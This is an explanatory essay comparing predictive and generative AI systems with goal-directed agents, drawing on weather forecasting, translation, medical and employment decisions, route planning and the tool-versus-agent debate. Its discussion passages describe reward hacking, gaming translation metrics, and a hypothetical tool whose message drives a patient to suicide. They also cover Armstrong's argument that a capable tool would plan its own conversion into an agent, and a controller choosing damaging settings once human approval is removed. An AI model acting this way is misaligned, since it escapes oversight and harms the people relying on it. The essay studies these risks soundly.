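# Which automated tasks need AI systems that pursue objectives, and which need only prediction or generation

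## Prediction, generation and the pursuit of objectives

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems automate work in two broad ways. Some produce a forecast, a label, a translation or a picture, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. Others choose actions to bring about a result, such as winning a game or cooling a building. For example, a weather service only has to forecast Tuesday's weather correctly, whereas a self-driving taxi has to get its passenger to the destination, and every turn it makes changes what happens next.

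The difference matters partly because the two kinds of system fail differently. A forecaster can make wrong predictions, while a system that pursues an objective can also be very good at pursuing the wrong one. Which tasks need a system that pursues an objective is partly an empirical question, because developers have built or proposed both kinds for many of the same tasks, including route planning, chess, driving, recommending videos, writing software and scientific research.

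### Kinds of system

A *predictive model* is a model trained to match observations. Given an input, it outputs a forecast, a label or a probability. Most current ones are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, during training, an algorithm adjusts those weights when the model makes mistakes on its examples. A *generative model* is one trained to produce new text, images or designs resembling its training data.

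Prediction and generation overlap. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities and adding it to the document can generate an essay. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) prefer to call such systems predictive, because the word specifies that the output is a sample of observations of the world under some condition. They compare the procedure that collects text from the internet to a camera, and the model to a predictor of what the camera will show. A prompt sets the condition by supplying the start of a document, and the model predicts how that document would continue.

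An *objective* is a criterion for selecting a system's outputs or actions. Some objectives score the output itself. For instance, a *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, checks whether an output is correct. Other objectives score the output's effects in the world, such as whether a customer came back or a building used less power.

A *goal-directed system*, or agent, selects actions because of their expected outcomes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes such a system as using a model of how actions lead to outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly on some criteria. A language model that continues the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" outputs a plan without pursuing it, so writing a plan is not enough to make a system an agent. Researchers dispute how to test for agency in less obvious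 cases. In the AI industry, "agent" usually means a language model with a memory, tools such as a web browser, and code that lets it work in a *closed loop*, in which it acts, observes the result and acts again.

Any system that acts needs a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of people or other systems. Developers collect pairs of situations and actions, such as what the road looked like and how far the driver turned the wheel, and train a model to predict the action from the situation. At run time, the system takes the action it predicts. The training uses no reward, so in form this is ordinary prediction. But people have goals, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model which imitates people is therefore imitating agents and may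 reproduce their aims and deceptions. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a pure predictor, which makes each output the best prediction available and never shapes early outputs to make later ones easier to predict, unless it is predicting an agent that would do so.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that a person or a program assigns to what the system did. In the standard form, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

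r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number a little below 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Because of this sum, a move that earns nothing today can still score well if it leads to reward later, and no human needs to have made that move before. But the method alone does not settle what kind of objective a system has. When developers reward a language model for correct answers to maths problems, as they now routinely do, the reward scores an output. When they reward a policy for the temperature of a building an hour later, it scores an effect in the world.

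Training with reward has a characteristic failure called *reward hacking*, in which the system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A different failure can occur even when the reward is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

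### Three places where optimisation can occur

*Optimisation* means searching among possibilities for one that scores well on a criterion. It can occur in training, in search while an AI system runs, and in choosing actions for their effects in the world.

Training optimises every learned model by searching through possible weights for ones that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In the paper's example, a designer searched through possible shapes for a bottle cap that keeps water in, but the cap itself does not search for anything. The paper puts image classifiers in the same category, at least in general. Training reduces the classifier's error rate, and the finished network turns pixels into labels.

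Some systems also search while they run. A chess program examines possible continuations before it picks a move. Tic-tac-toe needs nothing of the kind, because a few simple rules play it perfectly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues offer a toy model of when run-time search pays. Suppose a task comes in N different situations, each needing its own response. Training has a total budget T of optimisation to spend. Building a system that can itself contribute x units of search in each situation uses up f(x) of the budget, and the rest has to be spread over all N. Each situation then receives

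(T − f(x))/N + x.

As a made-up example, suppose T is 1,000 units and building a searcher uses 300 of them but adds the equivalent of 20 units to each situation. Each situation gets 1,000/N units without search and 700/N + 20 with it, so search is better when N exceeds 15. The paper acknowledges that the model's assumptions are questionable, but the direction of the result seems right, because preparing every response in advance gets harder as situations become more varied.

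Programs that search at run time can differ in what the search scores. In *Superintelligence 16*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Katja Grace (2014) imagines a person who wants paperclips and asks a program for advice. The program could search for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if carried out, or for the message that would yield the most paperclips once the person had read it. A search over plans will rank the most productive plan first even if it sounds so bad that nobody would follow it. A search over messages will favour persuasive ones, because the score depends on the reader's reaction. Both programs search hard, but only the one that searches over messages selects its output for its effect on the world.

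A system is "goal-directed" if it selects its outputs for their effects. A system optimised in training may or may not be goal-directed. A weather model, for example, can be the product of an enormous training run and still choose nothing. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues begin by admitting that nobody knows what goes on inside a language model trained on text. They list things it might turn out to be, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, and think a predictive model of the world is a plausible description.

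### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, distinguish between kinds of tasks, whereas the distinctions so far concern systems. They imagine two people who want to know about rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance, and the other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work.

Call the decision D, the uncertain outcome Y (here, rain) and the payoff P(D, Y). The effect of a change in the decision on the payoff has two parts:

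dP/dD = ∂P/∂D + ∂P/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D

The term ∂P/∂D is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Calculating it usually requires a prediction of Y, because the size of the effect depends on the outcome, just as the value of carrying an umbrella depends on whether it rains. The product ∂P/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D is the decision's indirect effect, through the outcome. It multiplies how much the payoff depends on Y by how much the decision changes Y, so calculating it requires knowledge of cause and effect.

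Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so ∂Y/∂D, the effect of the decision on the outcome, is zero and only the prediction matters. If carrying the umbrella means a loss of 1 and getting wet a loss of 10, leaving it at home has an expected loss of 10p, where p is the chance of rain. It makes sense to take the umbrella when 10p is greater than 1, so when the chance of rain exceeds 10%. The forecaster needs neither loss figure, because the objective belongs to the person deciding whether to take the umbrella. Someone in a suit that rain would ruin, for whom getting wet is a loss of 50, can use the same forecast with a threshold of 2%.

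For the rain dance, ∂P/∂D is the term that is zero (ignoring what the dancers charge), because the dance helps only if it brings rain. A forecast can't show whether it does. Suppose a village dances only when clouds have gathered. Its records will show that rain often follows dances, and a model trained on them will correctly predict rain on dance days. The model estimates p(y|x), the probability of rain (y) given that a dance (x) was observed, but the villagers need p(y|do(x)), the probability of rain if they choose to dance. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) emphasises that, however accurate the predictions, getting the second probability requires further assumptions or an experiment.

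Real decisions can come close to the umbrella case. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies within the year. Using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, they fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them, which would have brought the causal term back in. Among the remaining third of patients, 24% of those in the tenth with the highest predicted risk died in that window, compared with about 4% of patients overall. In a simulation, giving the operations of that riskiest tenth to eligible patients at lower risk averted 10,512 futile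 surgeries and redirected $158 million a year.

Tasks may not divide this cleanly. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* criticises the framework for leaving out the step from prediction to intervention. A school may accurately predict which students will fail and still not know what help would change the result. Acting on a forecast can also create a new causal link. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, some will do badly because they went untreated, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) therefore argues that developers should judge such models by what happens to patients rather than by predictive performance. So ∂Y/∂D = 0 is an assumption about how people will use a forecast as well as about the world.

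### Who chooses the action

When ∂Y/∂D is not zero, somebody has to choose an action for its effect. That need not be a machine. A model could estimate that rain dances do nothing and leave a person to cancel the booking. Bostrom's book sorts advanced AI systems into classes that differ in how much of the choosing they do:

- An *oracle* only answers questions.
- A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
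- A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.
- A *tool* is a system that its makers have not designed to behave in a goal-directed way.

*Superintelligence 15* (2014), Grace's notes on the same chapter, suggests that two separate scales underlie the classes: how goal-directed a system is, and how much say people keep in what it does. The classes do not fit these scales neatly, since an oracle might be a mere tool or an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Holden Karnofsky, who coined the term *tool AI*, used it more narrowly for a system that works out and displays the best option and leaves acting to a person. Whether such tools could stay competitive is disputed, and the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they could not.

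### Required, useful or cheapest to build

People who say that a task "needs" an agent can mean three different things. The strongest claim is that no system without an objective could do the task, however much data and computing power its builders had. A weaker claim is that prediction alone gives acceptable results, but an objective gives better ones. The weakest claim is that a system with an objective is the cheapest to build with current methods, even though one without an objective would do the task equally well.

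Carlsmith illustrates the last case with furniture. If people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, though no customer asked for flammability. He thinks something similar could happen with AI. Most useful tasks may lack large sets of training examples, and the most efficient way to automate them might be to train general planners that pick up new tasks quickly, whether or not any one task calls for planning. He adds that planning might also emerge as a by-product in a system optimised heavily for something else, such as predicting text.

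The strict claim is the hardest to support, because one working predictor would refute it, while repeated failures may only mean that nobody has yet found the right data or built a large enough model. Carlsmith places most weight on the usefulness of planning, but he warns that arguments of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI systems will need it too" have a poor track record. Claims about cost are easier to check, but they go out of date because a new training method can reverse them even when the task stays the same.

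## Weather forecasting and translation: predicting and generating

Weather forecasting suits a predictive model unusually well, because the weather does not respond to the forecast and each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within hours or days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs two global systems side by side. Its older Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates forecasts from the laws of physics. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in operation since February 2025, is a neural network trained on records of past weather.

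### How a learned forecaster works

Both systems start from the same estimate of current conditions. This estimate combines an earlier short-range forecast with around 60 million quality-controlled observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and other stations (ECMWF, 2025).

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes AIFS Single, the version that makes one forecast at a time. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 heights, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as the current state and repeats the step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

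Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the weather six hours ahead, using an archive from 1979 to 2022 that provides about 64,000 examples at six-hour intervals. In the second, the model runs on its own output for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, so that training also corrects errors that build up over successive steps. Both phases use the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the recorded weather, with weights that balance the variables.

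AIFS runs on its own output, a little like a system in a closed loop, but that output doesn't affect the atmosphere. The second phase of training may favour a six-hour state that helps the model predict the 72-hour state accurately. However, the model can't improve its score by making the weather easier to predict, because its output doesn't change the weather record it is scored against.

A forecasting model can, however, lower its squared error by blurring its forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 10 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 200, so its average is 100. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has a total squared error of 50. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 5 mm forecast, even though that outcome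 will not happen. Moldovan and colleagues note that models trained this way smooth out their forecasts at longer ranges.

Forecasters usually express uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 15 of 51 forecasts have rain in Zurich on Tuesday, the chance of rain is about 30%. To make a physics-based ensemble, forecasters run the model many times with small changes to the starting conditions or to the model itself. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes how the learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, also adds random noise inside the network so that each run produces a different possible future.

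ECMWF trained AIFS ENS with a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one quantity at one place, it equals

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where y is what happened, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over such draws. Lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. In the example of the two towns, consider the rain in one of them. An ensemble with 10 mm in half its members and none in the other half scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. An ensemble with 5 mm in every member scores 5, and so, on average, does one with 10 mm in every member. The best expected score always goes to the forecast whose probabilities match the real ones, so exaggerating a storm or playing it down gains nothing.

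### Forecasts against the physics-based model

AIFS now beats the physics-based system on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most surface and upper-air variables at ranges up to 15 days. For rain, AIFS gives up to one extra day of warning. It is also substantially better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their intensity. When the ensemble version went into operation in July 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported that it produced forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system, using about a thousandth of the energy. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems and added learned forecasts of waves and snow cover, which it found more accurate than those of the upgraded physics model (ECMWF, 2026).

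Wind near the ground is an exception. Lang and Magnusson found the physics-based ensemble more skilful for wind at 10 metres when they checked both ensembles against weather stations. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two for the same measure, using forecasts from autumn 2025 for 9,246 stations around the world. The raw AIFS forecasts were about 4% worse than the physics-based ones on the CRPS and about 3% worse on the error of the median forecast, at every range from one to 15 days.

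Most users who need forecasts for a particular place would correct the raw forecasts first. When Kocsis and Baran did this, fitting simple statistical corrections to the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations, the gap between the two systems shrank considerably. With the better of their two methods, the physics-based model kept a significant advantage only up to day four and on day 15. The raw forecasts of both systems had scored worse than a baseline that used only each station's 50 most recent observations, so the correction mattered more than the choice of system. These results predate the 2026 upgrades.

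Kocsis and Baran think resolution may explain part of the difference, since AIFS uses a grid of about 30 km and the physics-based model uses one of 9 km. Resolution may also have mattered in April 2025, when Storm Hans brought as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles warned early of a possible extreme event but underestimated the rain, AIFS by more. During a heatwave in France at the end of that month, however, AIFS came closer to the observed temperatures.

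Other errors come from learning without physical laws. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, or more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this with a final layer that sets negative amounts to zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total, which substantially improved the rain forecasts. The ensemble version still produces traces of spurious drizzle in deserts.

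None of these failures suggests that the forecasting system needs an objective concerning the weather's effects. Finer grids, better data and limits on the output are all ways to make predictions more accurate. People act on forecasts by evacuating a coast or buying extra electricity, but these actions don't change the weather being forecast. AIFS still relies on ECMWF's physics-based methods for its starting conditions, so its success does not show that a learned model could handle the whole forecasting process alone.

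### Translation

Translation means generating text rather than forecasting something that will happen anyway, and a sentence can have many good translations. A generative model can do the task because people have already translated enormous amounts of text, and because a bilingual reader can judge a translation by comparing it with the original, without finding out what its readers did next.

The basic method trains a translation model to predict human translations. For a source sentence X and a human translation Y\*, training maximises log P(Y\*|X), the log of the probability the model gives to that translation, summed over all examples. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) identifies two weaknesses of this method. It does not teach the model which of two wrong translations is worse, and it never trains the model on its own mistakes. The method also does not directly optimise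 BLEU, the standard automatic score at the time, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

Google therefore tried a second stage of training, using reinforcement learning. The model generated translations, and training raised the probability of those that scored well on GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the human translation, then divides by the total number of such sequences in whichever of the two has more.

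Such a score can rank a worse translation above a better one. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat", which contains 18 sequences. The output "the cat sat on a mat" shares 11 of them and scores 0.61. The output "the cat sat on the hat" shares 14 and scores 0.78, though it names the wrong object.

On a set of English–French development sentences, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 32.0. Part of that gain was possible without reinforcement learning, by improving the search for a high-scoring sentence that translation systems carry out at run time. Google added two corrections to this search, one to offset its bias towards short sentences and one to penalise leaving out parts of the source. With the best settings, the model scored 31.4 without reinforcement learning and 32.2 with it, so the advantage fell from 1.7 points to 0.8. Human raters saw no real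 improvement from reinforcement learning. The gain may have been too small for them to notice easily, or the model may have become better at BLEU without becoming better at translation.

Automatic scores have improved since then, and many developers now train on them. One method, preference training, compares pairs of the model's outputs and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduced a version called Direct Quality Optimization, in which a model that estimates translation quality replaces human judges. It improved translation in all of a multilingual system's languages, even when the researchers applied it to only some of them, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. The paper attributes the gain to a mismatch between the task and the data, which makes sense because a model trained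 to predict human translations also learns to imitate careless ones.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports gains from reinforcement learning after ordinary training on examples. The reward was an average of BLEU and a similar score based on characters. Training on a diverse set of instructions gave stable gains, but when the instructions were built from narrow templates, the model improved on similar inputs and generalised poorly. Reward hacking is also a problem in multilingual translation, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) is devoted to mitigating it.

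The clearest recent evidence of a gap between automatic scores and translation quality comes from the annual competition at the WMT conference. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) evaluated 60 systems, first with automatic scores and then, for about half the language pairs, with human annotators. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but the human annotators rated it considerably below the best systems.

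Optimising for the scores is a plausible cause of such a drop, but it need not involve reinforcement learning. Some entrants did use one of the competition's own metrics as a reward in training, although the organisers had included that metric partly to reduce bias. A developer can also generate many translations of each sentence, without changing the model, and submit the one that scores highest on a metric. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic rankings might favour systems that re-rank their outputs like this. Both methods optimise the text for a score, one in training and the other at run time, and both will favour translations that the metric overrates.

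In the human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, did best overall. Translations by people reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training included reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, so its result does not show how well prediction alone would have done.

The supply of examples still seems to matter a great deal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best system averaged 11.5 for English to Maasai, a language with little text to learn from, while the best systems for the other language pairs all scored above 80. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the best system for Bhojpuri, which the organisers also class as low-resource, scored 94.5. Bhojpuri's closeness to Hindi may have helped.

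So translation systems learn mostly by predicting human examples, and training them on an objective can improve the result if the score is good enough. In all these systems, the objective scores the text. A shop could instead train a translation system on how many people buy a product after reading its translated description. That objective would score an effect in the world, and it would reward any mistranslation that increased sales.

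### When the decision is about a person

The joint-replacement study by Kleinberg and colleagues tries to extend the umbrella case to medicine by predicting who will die within a year of surgery. Its simulation averted thousands of futile operations by giving other patients the surgeries planned for the riskiest tenth. But it also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation averted.

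That ratio depends on where the threshold is set. Among the 1% of patients at highest risk, 43.5% died in the period (this is the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 56%), or about 1.3 survivors for each death. A more accurate model would improve the ratio at every threshold, but no model can determine how many people should wait in pain to prevent one futile operation.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the whole practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that problems like the umbrella are rare in this area, and report that they found none in which the best intervention could be identified without causal modelling. Their argument doesn't apply to weather forecasts, or to traffic forecasts, which they explicitly exclude because these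 don't concern an individual's outcomes.

Wang and colleagues object mainly that the surgery example predicts who will die and not who will benefit. Patients who survive the year may still have severe complications, and they recover at different speeds. Patients also want different things, and some might choose surgery despite the risk. In terms of the umbrella calculation, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that knowing whether a patient will survive is enough to know the payoff from surgery, and Wang and colleagues deny this.

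Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. If the riskiest patients also most needed a new joint, they should have had more doctor's visits for joint pain, more physical therapy and more injections. These did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The evidence is indirect, because it measures past treatment rather than the benefit of surgery, but it counts against the idea that the model would take operations away from those who need them most.

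Wang and colleagues also concede that their objection is weaker if the proposal is only to reallocate surgery from the riskiest 1% of patients. That seems right, because a prediction that someone will very likely die within the year is almost enough to decide against surgery, even if the joint hurts a lot. The likely benefit of the operation and the patient's preferences matter much more when the chance of dying is one in four.

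Another problem is that a prediction cannot add options to the list. Kleinberg and colleagues also give the example of a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, which depends on what the defendant would do if released. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates made them more likely to turn up. A model could predict very accurately who will miss court without ever generating the option of sending a reminder.

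Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out more exactly when prediction is enough. Suppose an employment office has a limited number of places on a training course. Let Y(0) be the number of weeks a person with characteristics x would stay unemployed without the course, and Y(1) the number with it. The office could offer places to people at high risk, for whom

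E[Y(0) | x] > t

or to people who would benefit most, for whom

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x] > t

where t is a threshold that depends on the number of places. As an invented example, Anna would be unemployed for 30 weeks without the course and 29 with it, and Ben for 15 weeks without it and 10 with it. The first rule chooses Anna and the second chooses Ben.

The rules agree when the people at highest risk are also those whom the intervention helps most, but this is not always the case. Liu and colleagues discuss a US scheme that used predicted time on unemployment benefits to decide who had to attend employment services. A study of the scheme found that these predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. More accurate predictions of time on benefits would still not have shown whom the services would help most.

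Predicting who will have a bad outcome can be enough if the planned intervention works well for nearly everyone who would otherwise have that outcome. Liu and colleagues give the example of Los Angeles County, where researchers used records from several public services to predict who would become homeless, so that the county could offer those people cash. If cash is extremely effective at preventing homelessness, differences between recipients hardly matter and the county mainly needs to know whom to contact. However, the predictions cannot confirm that cash has this effect.

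Choosing people by risk can also make sense even when benefits vary. A society may think the worst-off should come first. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. To estimate benefit, an office would need a randomised trial or strong assumptions about how it allocated places in the past.

Studies of whole programmes suggest that results depend heavily on what people do with a prediction. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak or no effects on students. Accuracy may even be misleading in such settings, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as *When accurate prediction models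 yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows.

Wang and colleagues are therefore probably right that pure prediction problems are uncommon when decisions concern people, though "none" seems too strong. But even when a decision requires knowledge of cause and effect, a person can make it with a model's advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each job seeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

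## Route planning and data centre cooling: advice compared with direct control

The caseworkers in the employment pilot could ignore their tool's advice, and mostly did. Drivers tend to trust a route planner more, and many follow it turn by turn. But the planner only gives advice, which is why Google Maps became the standard example in a debate over whether advanced AI could stay in an advisory role. Data centre cooling is useful for comparing advice with direct control because Google's first cooling system recommended settings to human operators, and its second changed the settings itself.

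### How a route planner chooses

A route planner treats the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and roads are links between them. Each link has a cost, such as the predicted time to drive along it in current traffic. One standard way to find a cheap path is A* search (pronounced "A star"). For each junction n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the driving time from the start to that junction and h(n) is an optimistic estimate of the time from there to the destination, such as the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed limit. The search always continues from the junction with the lowest f.

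Suppose junction A is 4 minutes from the start and at least 9 from the destination, while junction B is 6 minutes from the start and at least 5 from the destination. Adding these times gives scores of 13 for A and 11 for B, so the search continues from B. If this leads to a complete route of 12 minutes, the search can stop, because no route through A can take less than 13. As long as h, the estimate of the remaining time, is never too high, the result is the fastest route according to the predicted times.

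This can be too slow on a large map. A weighted version multiplies h by a number such as 1.5, which makes the search head more directly towards the destination and usually examine fewer junctions. With a weight of 1.5, the route may take up to 1.5 times as long as the fastest one.

A route planner therefore combines prediction with optimisation at run time. It scores each route by how long it would take to drive. The score doesn't depend on how the driver reacts to the screen, so the planner resembles Grace's paperclip program that searches over plans rather than the one that searches over messages.

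### Karnofsky's proposal and two replies

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work the same way. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for assuming that such AI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which divides a program's work into two steps. First, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. Then the agent carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

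Karnofsky thinks programmers can usually separate these steps and then choose which second step to write. Nothing in such a tool would push it towards misleading anyone, because no part of it scores what the user ends up believing or doing. He also answers the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. It could treat its existing data as fixed and display a recommendation to collect more if that would help.

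The two steps are easy to separate in a route planner, but not in every learned system. For example, a policy trained to copy drivers may map a camera image straight to a steering angle, without producing scored options that it could display instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He points out that even Google Maps can't check every route, and says he would build it with A* or weighted A*. A planner for arbitrary problems would need four components that nobody then knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model that predicts the consequences of actions, a way to find good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain the chosen plan. An agent would need much the same components, so Yudkowsky expects the two to be far more similar in their internal workings than in their outward behaviour.

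Explaining its advice is a particular problem for a tool. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could include the user's understanding in the program's score, but the program would then be selecting messages for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient gives up and ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

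Yudkowsky also disputes Karnofsky's claim that almost all software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and a car's stability control corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval. People overlook such software because they notice only the programs that require their input.

Yudkowsky seems right about most software. But his worry about explanations depends on how hard a plan is to check, and routes are easy to check. The driver can see the whole route on a map and will soon find out whether the predicted time was accurate. Karnofsky's distinction holds up well for such systems, but a person's approval offers less protection as plans become harder for that person to understand.

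The researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most useful of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might just include steps that lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

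One objection from commenters was that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. Others said that the tool would need a model of its own workings, or that the argument concerned hypothetical systems too vague to analyse. Armstrong answered that he could construct a toy case where the argument holds, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

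The argument doesn't extend to route planners, which can only choose sequences of roads. It applies only if a planner's options include changing itself or its own role, and a person is willing to approve the change. At Google, people rather than the planner proposed the change.

### Why users might prefer agents

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relies on user demand rather than on anything a tool might recommend. The first of its two economic arguments is that people want results, and advice is only a substitute. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions wants to get to the destination without driving, which a self-driving car would make possible.

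His second argument is that a slow human step limits the whole process. Suppose each decision takes ten minutes, five for a computer to prepare it and five for a person to approve it. A computer ten times as fast cuts the total to 5.5 minutes, which makes the process about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave the person's five minutes, so improving the computer can't more than double the overall speed. In general, if the person takes a fraction h of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h.

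Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as computers get faster. With the faster computer, it accounts for 91% of the 5.5 minutes, and removing it would make the process 11 times as fast. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a delay of a fraction of a second can lose the trade. But the delay hardly matters where decisions are rare or speed has little value. A driver who spends ten seconds looking at a route before a half-hour trip wouldn't gain much by skipping that step.

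Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match or exceed tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. The policies open to an agent therefore include all those open to a tool. If V(π) is the value of following policy π, then

max V(π) over agent policies ≥ max V(π) over tool policies

because adding options can't lower a maximum. (He argues separately that agents will learn better too, since they can choose their own data.)

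The inequality is correct, but it concerns the best possible policies, and developers have to find a policy by training. To address this, Branwen assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a time horizon long enough for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the harm. A cooling system that learns by overheating servers may never produce enough benefit to make up for the damage.

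The proof also assumes that V measures what people care about. More options guarantee a higher maximum only on the criterion that the system uses. Suppose a controller's score counts only energy saved. The best setting that an operator would approve saves 10 units and does no harm. Another setting saves 12 but causes 20 units' worth of wear on a compressor, so an operator who knew about compressors would reject it. A system with direct control of the plant would choose the second setting because it scores higher, and the owner would be 18 units worse off than under the first.

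### When many drivers take the same advice

Choosing a route for a single driver is close to the umbrella case, because one car barely changes the traffic. The comparison fails for a service with many thousands of users. Branwen notes that drivers who follow a planner's directions change the traffic it predicts, and that optimising each trip separately can produce *Braess's paradox*, in which an extra road makes everyone slower.

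The standard example has 4,000 drivers and two routes between the same two points. The first route starts with a narrow road that takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it, then a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The second has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. With 2,000 drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Adding a very short link between the midpoints of the two routes lets each driver take the first narrow road, cross over and take the second narrow road. This is the fastest choice for each driver whatever the others do, but when all 4,000 make it, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver gains by switching back, because either original route would now take 85 minutes.

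A planner that reveals a little-known shortcut can have the same effect as building the link, even if its advice to each driver is accurate. To restore the 65-minute trips, the planner would have to hide the shortcut or persuade drivers not to use it. It would then be choosing its advice for the effect on traffic, which would make it goal-directed by this definition, even though people still did all the driving.

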